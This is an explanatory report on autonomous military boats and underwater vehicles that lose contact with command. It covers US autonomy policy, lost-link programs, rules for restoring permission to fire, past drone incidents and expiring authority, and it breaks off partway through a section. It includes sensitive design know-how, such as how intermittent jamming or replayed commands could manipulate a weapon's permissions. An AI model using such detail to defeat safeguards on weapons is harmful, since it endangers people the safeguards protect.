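# Autonomous military fleets out of contact with command: how they fail, how remote updates change them, and how their reliability is established

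## What these fleets are and how they can fail

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades, but have mostly kept them near the people responsible for them and run them for short periods. A warship's automatic anti-missile gun, for example, works for a few minutes at a time with the crew aboard. Navies and arms companies are now working towards groups of uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles that stay at sea for weeks or months, lose contact with their commanders for part of that time, and receive new software remotely when contact returns.

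According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for the US Congress, the expected benefit of lethal autonomous weapons is that they could operate where communications are poor or an enemy has blocked them. An ordinary drone needs a radio link to its pilot. An autonomous weapon can operate without one, but people then lose their means of finding out that something has gone wrong and correcting it.

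### The American categories

Much of the vocabulary comes from Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last revised it in 2023, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* recounts. Other governments define the terms differently and have argued over the definitions in treaty talks for years.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons mainly by who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. That group can be a particular flotilla but not a type of warship. A homing missile that finds its own way to the ship an operator chose is semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon picks the target itself. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can stop an engagement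 before the damage becomes unacceptable.

An operator can stop an uncrewed boat's weapon only through the command link, which carries people's orders to the machine and its reports back to them. When the link has been down for longer than a set time, the boat is in a state engineers call lost link. Unless its designers programmed it to hold fire in that state, its operator-supervised weapon can still pick targets, and nobody can stop it.

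The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. It exempts several uses, including operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against equipment rather than people. A gun on an uncrewed boat might therefore go to sea without that review because it has a supervisor, even though the supervisor will be out of reach for part of the voyage. The better reading seems to be that a weapon intended to operate for weeks without contact is not operator-supervised, but this is not explicit in the policy.

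The directive also has no separate rule for lost communications. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, along with coding errors and human mistakes. The closest requirement is that a weapon complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise either stop or get more input from an operator. A weapon that is out of contact can't get that input, so it must stop if it can't stay within those limits.

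The directive's best-known requirement, that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", does not fill the gap. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the operational environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without a human in the loop. On that reading, a fleet could be out of contact for a month and still comply, as long as someone made a sound decision to deploy it.

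The directive also excludes mines and unarmed platforms, which have the longest record of operating unattended. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that people routinely conflate the categories. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* contains an argument for widening them, so that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets would itself count as a weapon system. Updating that software would then count as changing a weapon, even if the drone stayed the same. The Department of Defense already partly treats updates this way, since it requires a new senior review when new algorithms take a weapon substantially outside what officials approved.

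### Whether the definitions still stand

The 2023 definitions may change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) dates the order to June 5, so the update was due by September 3. Tan reported that it was still pending on July 24. No new text has turned up in news coverage through early December 2026, though the Pentagon may have issued one that the press did not report. The 2023 definitions are the ones to use until a new version appears.

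A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would contain the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

The presidential order also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition is hard to apply to isolated fleets, because nobody can monitor a vehicle while it is silent on the seabed. The phrase "as needed" may be flexible enough to allow such gaps, or checks before and after each silent period may count as monitoring. A new directive would be the natural place to settle this.

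### What could stay out for weeks

Many machines have endurance, autonomy or weapons, but few have all three. The US Navy's test craft have made some of the longest voyages by uncrewed surface vessels. In 2023 the Navy sent four of them, Sea Hunter, Seahawk, Ranger and Mariner, across the Pacific on a deployment of several months, with people supervising from a distance and at times aboard. Ukraine has the most experience using such vessels in combat. Its explosive boats have hit Russian warships in the Black Sea since 2022, but operators have mostly steered them by remote link, on trips well short of weeks at sea.

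Large underwater vehicles come closer to the hard case, because water cuts them off from command even when nobody intends it. Boeing builds the Orca for the US Navy, and Anduril builds the Ghost Shark for the Australian navy. Both are designed for long voyages without a crew. China showed large uncrewed underwater vehicles at its military parade in September 2025. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that is supposed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. There is little public information about what the Chinese and Russian vehicles would do without orders.

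Sea mines have operated without orders for far longer than any of these. Most explode when a ship comes near. The American Captor, a Cold War mine moored in deep water, instead detected submarines by their sound and released a homing torpedo at one. By the plain words of the definition, it selected and engaged a target, so only the exclusion of mines would keep such a weapon outside the directive.

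A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, which attacks radar transmitters, flies for hours rather than weeks. This section covers such munitions because a launcher can store them, and a launcher on an uncrewed boat could hold them for months before launch.

In the United States, many of these programmes may soon come under one headquarters. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on September 30, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service is to set up a component of it. The command is still only a plan. According to a legal guide in the National Law Review, the president can create it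 himself if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

The latest deadlines come from a memo of November 30 that Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained:

- December 4, 2026: guidance goes out to the armed forces, including directions on robotics careers.
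- December 31, 2026: officials confer with Congress on the proposed powers.
- January 7, 2027: the Pentagon sends the president its choice of commander.
- October 1, 2027: the command reaches initial operational capability.

The officials in charge of the plan want each regional command to assemble its own mix of machines, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. That suits the Pacific and Europe, which have different needs, but more kinds of machine mean more versions of software to test and repair. The National Law Review notes that a Senate committee's bill would give a similar command authority over operational testing. The people under pressure to field these systems would then also help judge whether they work.

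### Why contact breaks, and for how long

An enemy can jam a link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, so the receiver cannot pick out the signal. Jamming is usually local, and it ends when the jammer moves away or is destroyed. Seawater blocks radio signals more completely. It absorbs satellite frequencies within a very short distance, so a submerged vehicle has to surface or raise an antenna to exchange data by satellite. Very low radio frequencies reach somewhat deeper but carry little data, and in practice only to the vehicle. Sound travels a long way under water, but it also carries little data, and an enemy may detect it.

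Commanders sometimes order radio silence because a transmission gives away the sender's position. A silent boat may still be able to receive orders, even though it sends no reports. Satellite networks can also fail for many users at once, as Starlink's did in August 2025, and sometimes an antenna breaks. The boat may be unable to tell these causes apart, because each can leave it with no signal. Headquarters can't tell from the silence alone whether a boat is following orders or has sunk.

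When judging a fleet, how long it has been out of contact often matters more than why. Gaps of minutes come from a wave over the antenna or a passing jammer. Afterwards the machine nearly always works as well as before and its orders still apply, so the main concern is what it did during the gap. After days in a submerged transit or a jammed strait, the information on board is out of date because ships have moved and commanders may have changed their minds. Gaps of months could come from a vehicle that waits on the seabed by design, a war that destroys satellites faster than anyone replaces them, or a radio that fails where no repair ship can go. By then parts have worn, the season has changed and the software may be several versions behind. These boundaries are rough, and a fast-moving war could make orders obsolete within an hour.

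### Four kinds of failure

The simplest failures are mechanical. If weed clogs the cooling-water intake on an uncrewed boat, there is no crew to clear it, so the engine overheats and the boat drifts with its weapons still on board.

A vessel's orders can become outdated even when every part of it works. Suppose commanders send a vessel to attack any warship that leaves a certain harbour, and two weeks later the two countries sign a ceasefire. If the news hasn't reached the vessel, it will still have orders to attack, and a technician who inspected it would find nothing wrong.

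Models can also become less accurate as conditions change. A model is a program that learns its behaviour from data rather than following written rules. Suppose engineers trained one to recognise ships by their sound, using recordings from winter. In summer the surface water warms and sound bends differently, so a fishing boat starts to sound like something on the target list. This growing mismatch between the training conditions and the present ones is called drift. The program has not changed, so a check that its files are intact would find no problem.

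An update can introduce new errors. For example, a new version of the model might recognise the enemy's latest frigate but mistake a hospital ship for a target, which the old version never did. Engineers call such a case a negative flip. Average accuracy can hide it, since the average may well have gone up. A bad update can also mislead every boat that installs it, whereas an intake clogged with weed stops only one boat.

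The Department of Defense has safeguards against many of these failures, but several work only while the fleet is in contact with command. Before a weapon is fielded, officials must verify that monitoring is in place to detect changes in its environment, data and use. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Isolation therefore lets a vessel's orders and models go out of date and also blocks the update that would correct them. An update can't repair worn parts or unclog an intake, but it could slow the engine down, and a report from the vessel could bring a tug. As an invented example, suppose forty vessels each make contact once every thirty days, on evenly staggered dates, and engineers have a fix ready today for a dangerous flaw. The average vessel waits fifteen days for the fix, so the fleet spends 40 × 15 = 600 vessel-days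 at sea with a known flaw. More frequent contact would shorten that wait, and a limit built in beforehand could at least stop the vessels from doing anything dangerous in the meantime.

Different failures can also look alike. Barnacles on a sonar muffle the sound, which can cause the same model errors as drift. Engineers who see a few wrong reports after a long silence may retrain the model when the sonar only needed cleaning. They may then send the whole fleet an unnecessary update, along with any negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

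### How thin the direct evidence is

According to the Congressional Research Service, lethal autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread development as of March 2026. A month later, its analysts wrote in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that they knew of no public case of a US autonomous weapon containing a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). However, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes unpublished targeting doctrine from April in which military planners say that future war may require completely autonomous systems. In the same report, a Pentagon official insists that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

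There can be a public record of how an armed, AI-guided fleet failed during months out of contact only if such a fleet exists and its owner is willing to publish the failures. A Senate committee's bill would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which might provide some of that record. The bill was not yet law when the Arms Control Association published *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, and the testing office that the bill relies on faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

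In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the proportions mean little. Still, if nobody has planned how to monitor a system within reach, drift in one that reports once a month would probably go unnoticed.

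Most of the usable evidence has to come from other machines. Test vessels have the most similar hardware, but they sail with technicians on call and without an enemy trying to fool them. Unarmed drones lose their links often enough to show which automatic responses work, although a wrong response causes a crash rather than an attack on the wrong ship. Spacecraft run for years without repair and receive new software over slow links, but their engineers, unlike a commander facing a jammer, can usually predict when the next contact will come. Mines are the best guide to weapons that must shut themselves off after a long wait, but a poor guide to anything that learns from data. Civilian software provides the fullest record of failed updates, but most of the broken machines are back online within days and somebody can reach the rest in person.

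## Deciding what a system does when the link drops

Designers have to choose a vehicle's lost-link behaviour before it leaves port, because nobody can send it new instructions once the link has failed. They must decide how the vehicle detects the loss, how long it waits before treating the loss as real, what it may still do, where it goes, and what restores its permissions when contact returns. The last choice is easy to neglect, but a boat that holds fire while cut off is still dangerous if half a second of signal is enough to restore its permission to fire.

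### Noticing the loss

A vehicle that receives nothing from headquarters can't tell whether the link has failed or headquarters has nothing to send. Engineers therefore usually make the two ends exchange short routine messages, called heartbeats, at fixed intervals. The vehicle counts missed heartbeats and declares the link lost when the count reaches a limit. It also needs replies to its own messages. Otherwise, a boat with a broken transmitter would keep receiving heartbeats and carry on as if supervised, while its supervisor received nothing from it.

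Suppose a boat expects a heartbeat signal every second, and one in ten goes missing at random even when the link is good. If the boat declares the link lost after three misses in a row, it will raise a false alarm about three times an hour (3,600 × 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 3.2, where the factor of 0.9 avoids counting a long gap twice). If it waits for six misses, a false alarm comes about once in 13 days. At 30 knots, the boat travels only 46 metres in the extra three seconds. Real losses bunch together, because a wave over the antenna blocks several heartbeats in a row, so designers need a longer wait than this calculation gives and would have to measure outages at sea to set it.

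A boat that loses contact may need to stop firing sooner than it needs to change course. In open water it can usually hold its course for a minute without contact and do no harm, but in that minute it could fire on the wrong ship. Designers can set separate limits, so that the boat holds fire after a couple of missed heartbeats and turns for home only after several minutes. A false alarm then prevents the boat from firing for a few seconds but doesn't end its voyage.

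Heartbeats don't work for an underwater vehicle, which is out of radio contact whenever it is deep. Instead, it can come up at scheduled times to call headquarters. It may miss a call only because an enemy ship was overhead, so designers might allow three misses before it declares a lost link. If the calls are daily, it will have been out of contact for three days by then. A rule that the vehicle must hold fire once it declares a lost link would not apply during those three days, so designers also have to decide what it may do while it is out of contact but has not declared a lost link.

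### What the weapon may still do

A boat that loses its link still has its engine, sensors and position. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that designers should list the conditions for each class of action separately. His classes are navigating, transmitting, nominating a target, tracking it, recommending an engagement and executing one. The conditions might include healthy sensors, a trustworthy position, a recent identification of the target and an operator in contact. When one condition fails, the system loses only the permissions that depended on it. For example, a boat that has lost contact with its operator could keep tracking a frigate but could not fire at it.

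Firing is the hardest case, because "carrying on" can mean anything from finishing an attack that an operator began to starting a new one without an operator. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link, as Tan explains. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal and use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence describes as an autonomous loitering munition, can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator.

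Even the mild case becomes difficult if time passes between choosing the target and attacking it. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones are allowed to hunt them one by one, since some of the tanks they find might never have belonged to the formation. With a working link, an operator could look at the new situation and choose again. Without one, the designers need to have decided in advance what the drones should do, and the cautious rule is that permission to attack ends when the formation breaks up.

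It can also be hard to establish afterwards what a weapon did on its own. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. Some analysts concluded that the drones had attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that the drone was acting fully autonomously. Investigators could settle such arguments if they recovered an onboard log of each loss of link and what the weapon was permitted to do at the time.

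### The American rule, and its removal

The Pentagon used to restrict what semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms could do when communications degraded or failed. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required designers to ensure that these weapons would not then select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

The 2023 directive omits that rule, and the earlier document that contained it has been cancelled, so the rule is no longer current policy. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, called the revision "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

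The removal probably matters less than it first appears. The 2012 rule was one of the conditions for skipping review by senior officials, so a weapon that broke it could still go ahead if they approved. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon can skip the review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work as an autonomous weapon. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, reads this in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* as clarifying that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review. A boat that switched to choosing its own targets when the link dropped would have such a mode, and would need approval unless another exemption applied.

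The old wording included a specific requirement, now removed, that a tester could check by cutting the link and watching what the system did. The current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its makers intend. If a software fault made a boat pick new targets while an enemy jammed it, that behaviour would be unintended, so the fault would fall under the general duty to minimise failures. The Department of Defense says this duty means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, and does not require the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A programme office could therefore argue that some risk of unintended engagements during jamming is acceptable, which would have been much harder to argue under the old wording.

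Neither version of the directive includes a lost-communications rule for fully autonomous weapons. They are subject only to the general requirement to stop or ask an operator when they can't keep to the commander's limits on time and area. Scharre points out that the area limit was new in 2023, and concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the limits can be generous, such as thirty days and two hundred miles of coast. The directive doesn't specify whether losing the link should by itself end an engagement, how quickly, or what should happen when the link comes back.

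The gap is widest for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. These weapons can skip senior review if they have a supervisor. According to Scharre, the 2012 directive required senior approval to put a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle. Without that approval, such weapons had to stay where people were present, so that someone could shut down a malfunctioning one by hand. Scharre also notes that weapons defending crewed ships can skip review only if they are for intercepting sudden or massed attacks, a restriction that does not apply to those defending uncrewed vessels.

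The Pentagon's testing rules fill part of the gap. When engineers change a weapon after its first operational tests, testers must identify any new operating states, and changes to how the weapon moves between states may lead to a retest of the whole system. "Link lost" and "link restored" are natural examples of such states, so a new lost-link program ought to bring new testing, although the Pentagon's testing office has discretion over how much.

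### Where the vehicle goes

After the weapon's permissions have been reduced, the vehicle still has to go somewhere. The right choice depends heavily on the type of vehicle, mainly because an aircraft can't stop.

| Option | Aircraft | Surface boat | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | Possible until fuel runs low, but it may cross airspace where other pilots don't expect it | Possible for days, with shipping and coastlines as the main hazards | The normal state, since water blocks radio anyway |
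| Wait for contact | Must usually circle and burn fuel, so hours at most | Can hold position or drift, but an enemy can board it | Can wait for long periods, on the seabed if it is shallow enough |
| Return | A common default, if navigation still works | Slow, and may lead an enemy to its base | Has to approach home waters, where its own side may take it for an intruder |
| Stop | Only by landing or crashing | Easy, but leaves an obstacle in the water | Floats up and reveals itself, or sinks and may be lost |
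| Deactivate the weapon | Possible in flight, but the aircraft must still come down | Possible, but someone must still collect it | Possible, but hard for anyone else to confirm |

Designers can combine these into a sequence. A boat might hold fire at once, try its other radios, keep its course for ten minutes, leave the shipping lane and wait there for six hours, and then go home. Each step gives the link more time to recover before the boat takes a more drastic one. A commander can change the sequence for each mission, since a boat three weeks from port should have a different plan from one two hours away.

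If every boat turns for home when it loses contact, an enemy can clear a strait of them by jamming their command link. The enemy may also learn the route by watching a few boats leave, then wait along it. Varying the route helps, as does sending the boats to a meeting point instead of a base. But a boat must know its position to do either, and an enemy who jams the command link may jam satellite navigation as well. An aircraft that loses both may have to rely on its own motion sensors, whose errors grow as it flies.

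Deactivation works best as the last step in the sequence. If the boat disabled its weapon after every short outage, it would soon be useless, but if it never did, it could drift ashore months later still armed. How many days or months permission to use force should last is a separate decision, because that limit has to apply even when the link is working normally.

### Getting permissions back

Oktenli focuses mainly on what happens after the link returns. He thinks the Pentagon has most of what it needs to handle a lost link, but no explicit test of how a weapon regains permissions. In his example, a loitering munition loses its data link, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors. It correctly gives up its permission to attack. Then the link flickers back, or a target track steadies for a few seconds. If the software restores permissions as readily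 as it removes them, a single good reading could restore full permission.

Oktenli's rule is that a system should lose permissions immediately and regain them slowly. Before regaining one, the system might need good evidence that lasts for a set time, agreement from an independent sensor, fresh input from an operator, or some combination. Engineers call this hysteresis. A thermostat uses it when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that the boiler doesn't keep switching on and off at 20. Without it, a weapon can switch repeatedly between being allowed to fire and not, which Oktenli calls permission flapping.

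Oktenli doesn't give a holding time, and he argues that the right rule will differ between weapons and missions, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a boat's gun may engage new targets only while a supervisor is in contact, and an enemy jammer interrupts the link for a second or two at a time. One version of the software restores permission as soon as the link returns. The other has a five-second holding time, so it restores permission only after the link has stayed up for five unbroken seconds.

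| Second | Link | Without a holding time | With a five-second holding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Up | May fire | May fire |
| 3–4 | Down | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| 5 | Up | May fire | Holds fire; count reaches 1 |
| 6 | Down | Holds fire | Holds fire; count returns to 0 |
| 7–8 | Up | May fire | Holds fire; count reaches 2 |
| 9 | Down | Holds fire | Holds fire; count returns to 0 |
| 10–14 | Up | May fire | Holds fire; count reaches 5 |
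| 15–16 | Up | May fire | May fire |

Without the holding time, the gun loses and regains permission to fire three times in eight seconds. In seconds 5, 7 and 8 it may fire because it formally has a supervisor, but a person who has just regained a picture can hardly understand it and send an order to stop within a second or two. With the holding time, the gun does not fire from second 3 to second 14. This suggests that the holding time should be at least as long as a supervisor needs to receive the picture, understand it and stop the gun. Measuring that time with real operators would be a fairly cheap experiment.

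The holding time also has a drawback that the table doesn't show. If the enemy jams for one second in every five, the link never stays up for more than four seconds, so the count never reaches five and the gun never gets its permission back. Jamming for 20 per cent of the time therefore keeps the gun from firing at all, whereas without the holding time it would do so only while the jammer was transmitting. Designers could soften the rule, for instance by requiring contact in eight of the last ten seconds, but the gun would then keep its permission almost throughout this pattern of jamming. It may be better to let a supervisor restore permission with a deliberate command, which could get through in one of the four-second gaps, although the next interruption would withdraw permission again.

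Oktenli's second safeguard ties each restored permission to the evidence that justified it. The permission lapses if the target track, the position or the model version changes before the weapon fires. This matters for a fleet that receives updates when contact returns. If a boat reconnects, gets permission to attack a ship that its old model identified, and then installs a new model that identifies the ship differently, the old permission should lapse.

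Testers could check this by plotting the weapon's permissions second by second during a simulated attack. Oktenli wants them to see whether permission ends where the designers said it would, whether it returns too early, and whether pulses of jamming can switch it on and off repeatedly. The Pentagon already requires tests against electronic attack and in degraded states, so testers would mostly need to record one more variable. However, Oktenli argues for the rule without a trial or simulation to show how many mistaken attacks it would prevent or how many legitimate ones it would block.

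### Whether jamming would create safe areas

The obvious military objection is that if an enemy knows jamming takes away a weapon's permission to attack, it will jam continuously and move ships safely through the jammed area. A navy that bought autonomous boats to fight without a link would then be unable to use them for that purpose.

Oktenli replies that an enemy will jam anyway, and that keeping full permissions when the evidence is bad "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would rather have designers plan a minimum set of useful functions for each weapon. A weapon barred from attacking could still navigate, sense, keep a track, reposition, relay data or return to a set area. A weapon could also keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree about them.

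The reply refutes the idea that permissions should stay the same whatever happens, but only partly answers the objection. Tracking an enemy ship doesn't stop it from passing through the strait. The track helps if some other weapon can use it, but the boat can't relay it over a jammed link, so the information may arrive too late. A weapon meant mainly to attack, such as a loitering munition with half an hour of fuel, may have no useful minimum.

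The exception for targets that several sensors agree on would shrink the safe area more than the rest of the reply would. A large warship with a distinctive radar, hull and engine sound might qualify if it is far out at sea, where fishing boats are rare. But a weapon that attacks such a ship while out of contact is choosing its own target, so allowing the attack has to be justified by how well the weapon recognises ships. The sensors must also be independent in practice, because agreement between the radar and the camera adds little if a single decoy can fool both.

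The safe area would also be smaller than the objection implies. A weapon that holds fire on new targets can still finish attacks on targets that an operator chose before the link dropped, as the 2012 rule allowed. Continuous jamming also reveals the jammer's position, so other weapons can attack it. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate, so the one-second-in-five jammer is the more worrying case. How much safety an enemy would gain depends on the strait, the jammer and the other forces nearby. Commanders should at least estimate the size of the safe area before accepting it in exchange for fewer mistaken attacks.

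### What has happened when links failed

The public record is skewed because a drone that loses its link and flies home doesn't make the news, and it mostly covers aircraft. The closest case to a fleet of autonomous boats came in August 2025, when a worldwide outage of the Starlink satellite network interrupted a US Navy test. According to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on internal Navy documents, the outage left two dozen uncrewed vessels bobbing off California and halted operations for almost an hour.

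Reuters did not report what the vessels' designers had programmed them to do. Drifting would fit a program that stops the engines, though someone nearby may have stopped them over a local radio. The vessels drifted for an hour off a friendly coast with no reported harm, but in a contested strait an enemy might have towed some of them away. The outage was also a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables many units at once. Two dozen boats stopped in a shipping channel might block it, while a single boat would only be an obstacle, so designers have to consider what happens when the whole fleet follows its lost-link program together.

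The Navy had already had trouble with Starlink that April while testing uncrewed boats and flying drones together in California. Controlling several vehicles at once used so much data that the network struggled to keep a solid connection, according to a Navy safety report that Reuters reviewed. The report also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. The connection was interrupted again in the weeks before the August outage, and the cause was unclear at the time. A fleet can therefore lose its links because it has too many vehicles for the network, even without enemy interference. If every boat sent its stored reports as soon as the network came back, the traffic might prolong the outage, which is a reason to have the boats reconnect in turn.

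Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Reuters that Starlink's wide coverage is worth the vulnerability. That seems reasonable for unarmed boats in a test, but less so for armed ones, because people also use the link to stop them. SpaceX, which runs the network, can also cut it off deliberately. Reuters had earlier reported that the company's owner, Elon Musk, switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops who were trying to retake territory. The White House has since ordered national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade the AI systems that US forces depend on. A boat that stops whenever one company's network stops would be hard to reconcile with that order, unless it had a second link or could do something useful without one.

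The main evidence for the aircraft cases is official statements and press accounts from the time. In August 2010 a Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. Its program should have sent it back to base, but it flew towards Washington and entered the restricted airspace around the capital before operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault. Engineers had planned for the loss of the link as a routine event, and the danger came from a second failure in the program meant to handle it.

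An armed Reaper drone caused more alarm over Afghanistan in September 2009. Reapers normally carry a preset route to follow if the link fails, but this one stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, and the US Air Force sent a crewed fighter to shoot it down. The Air Force gave no cause in its first announcement, so it is unclear from that account whether the drone failed to follow its route or followed one that somebody had entered wrongly.

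In January 2017, US Army soldiers in southern Arizona lost contact with a Shadow, a small unarmed drone they had launched, and assumed it had crashed nearby. A hiker found it more than a week later in the mountains near Denver, Colorado, several hundred miles away. A Shadow that loses its link is supposed to fly to a preset point, and the Army does not appear to have published a finding on why this one didn't. The more useful lesson may be that losing contact with a drone does not mean it has crashed, since this one kept flying after the soldiers lost contact.

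Russia's case is the most disputed. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down an S-70 Okhotnik, a large Russian combat drone, over eastern Ukraine, and the wreckage fell on Ukrainian-held territory. Most outside observers infer that the operators had lost control and that the pilot fired to keep the drone out of Ukrainian hands. Some blame a malfunction and others blame Ukrainian jamming. Russia has published neither the cause nor what the drone was programmed to do, so outsiders can't tell whether a lost-link program failed or the drone lacked a suitable one.

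None of these aircraft is known to have fired a weapon while out of contact. This is only mildly reassuring, because they were remotely piloted or experimental drones that generally needed an operator's command to fire, which an autonomous weapon does not need. In two of the cases, the last safeguard was a fighter pilot close enough to shoot the drone down. A boat three weeks from port has no such escort, so its last safeguard has to be on board, preferably separate from the software that may have failed.

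### The spacecraft command-loss timer

Spacecraft engineers have used an on-board safeguard of this kind, the command-loss timer, for decades. The timer counts down and restarts whenever the spacecraft receives a valid command. If it reaches zero, the spacecraft's software treats the silence as a possible fault in its own equipment and tries a list of remedies in turn, such as switching to a spare receiver, changing antennas or turning to point at Earth. It waits for a command after each remedy, so it doesn't have to identify why contact failed.

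NASA's Voyager 2 had to rely on its timer within a year of its launch in 1977. In April 1978, after controllers had gone a week without sending a command, the timer ran out and the spacecraft switched to its backup receiver. The backup was faulty and could pick up only a narrow band of frequencies. The software later switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed for good. Controllers could not order another switch, so they waited about a week for the timer to run out and return the spacecraft to the backup. They then worked out which frequency the backup could pick up, and they have used that receiver ever since.

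Voyager 2 had a similar safeguard in 2023, when controllers sent a wrong command that turned its antenna about two degrees away from Earth. The spacecraft resets its orientation automatically several times a year, and controllers could expect the next reset, in October, to restore contact. They reestablished contact sooner, in August, by sending an unusually powerful signal. Both the timer and the scheduled reset work without outside messages, so a mistake by the controllers couldn't disable them.

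Designers of a boat or underwater vehicle could copy much of this. After a set silence, the vehicle could restart its radio, switch antennas and try a second satellite network before ruling out an equipment or network fault. These steps are simple, and they cover ordinary breakdowns that the vehicle can't distinguish from jamming. The second network must be able to carry the traffic, and the Navy's complaints about several suppliers in April 2025 suggest that designers shouldn't assume it can.

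The comparison is weaker for the weapon. A spacecraft can wait a week for its timer because little around it changes, but a boat's gun needs to hold fire within seconds. Transmitting helps a spacecraft regain contact, but it could reveal a boat's position, so the boat may have to listen for a long time before it calls. If any valid command restarts the countdown, an enemy could record a command and resend it to keep the timer from ever running out, so the boat has to check that each command is new as well as genuine.

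## Setting limits on authority that end without contact

A lost-link program mainly governs the first minutes and hours of an outage. When an outage lasts for days, the greater danger is that the boat's orders no longer match what its commander wants. The commander can't withdraw those orders by radio, so designers need to make the boat's permission to use force expire automatically.

### How orders go stale

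An isolated boat can detect some of the changes that make its orders wrong. If refugees start to flee along the coast in small craft, its radar may pick up the extra traffic, though its software may misidentify the craft. But radar can't detect a ceasefire or a new rule of engagement, such as a ban on attacks near a neutral port. Navies also assign patrol areas to their submarines, partly to keep them from attacking each other. If headquarters redraws those areas during an outage, an underwater vehicle with the old map could treat an allied submarine as an intruder.

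Before radio, governments had to plan for ships acting on outdated orders. The Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States, required each side to return ships it captured after a deadline, which ranged from 12 days after ratification near the North American coast to 120 days in the most distant seas. In June 1815, after even the longest deadline had passed, the American warship Peacock met the British brig Nautilus near Java. The brig's commander said the war was over, but the American captain suspected a trick and demanded that he lower his flag. When he refused, the American captain opened fire, killing several of the brig's crew.

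Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant in the Philippines whose orders had no end date, kept fighting until 1974 because he took the leaflets announcing Japan's surrender for forgeries. He stopped when his former commander travelled there and relieved him in person. An autonomous boat would have to be just as suspicious, because an enemy could fake a message that the war had ended. If its orders also had no end date, only its own command could call it off, and it has lost contact with command.

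### Why no recall is certain

A puzzle in computer science called the two generals' problem shows that sending more messages can't fully solve this. Two generals camped on opposite sides of an enemy will win only if they attack together. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes attacking at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that the proposal arrived. The second confirms, but won't attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived, and so on.

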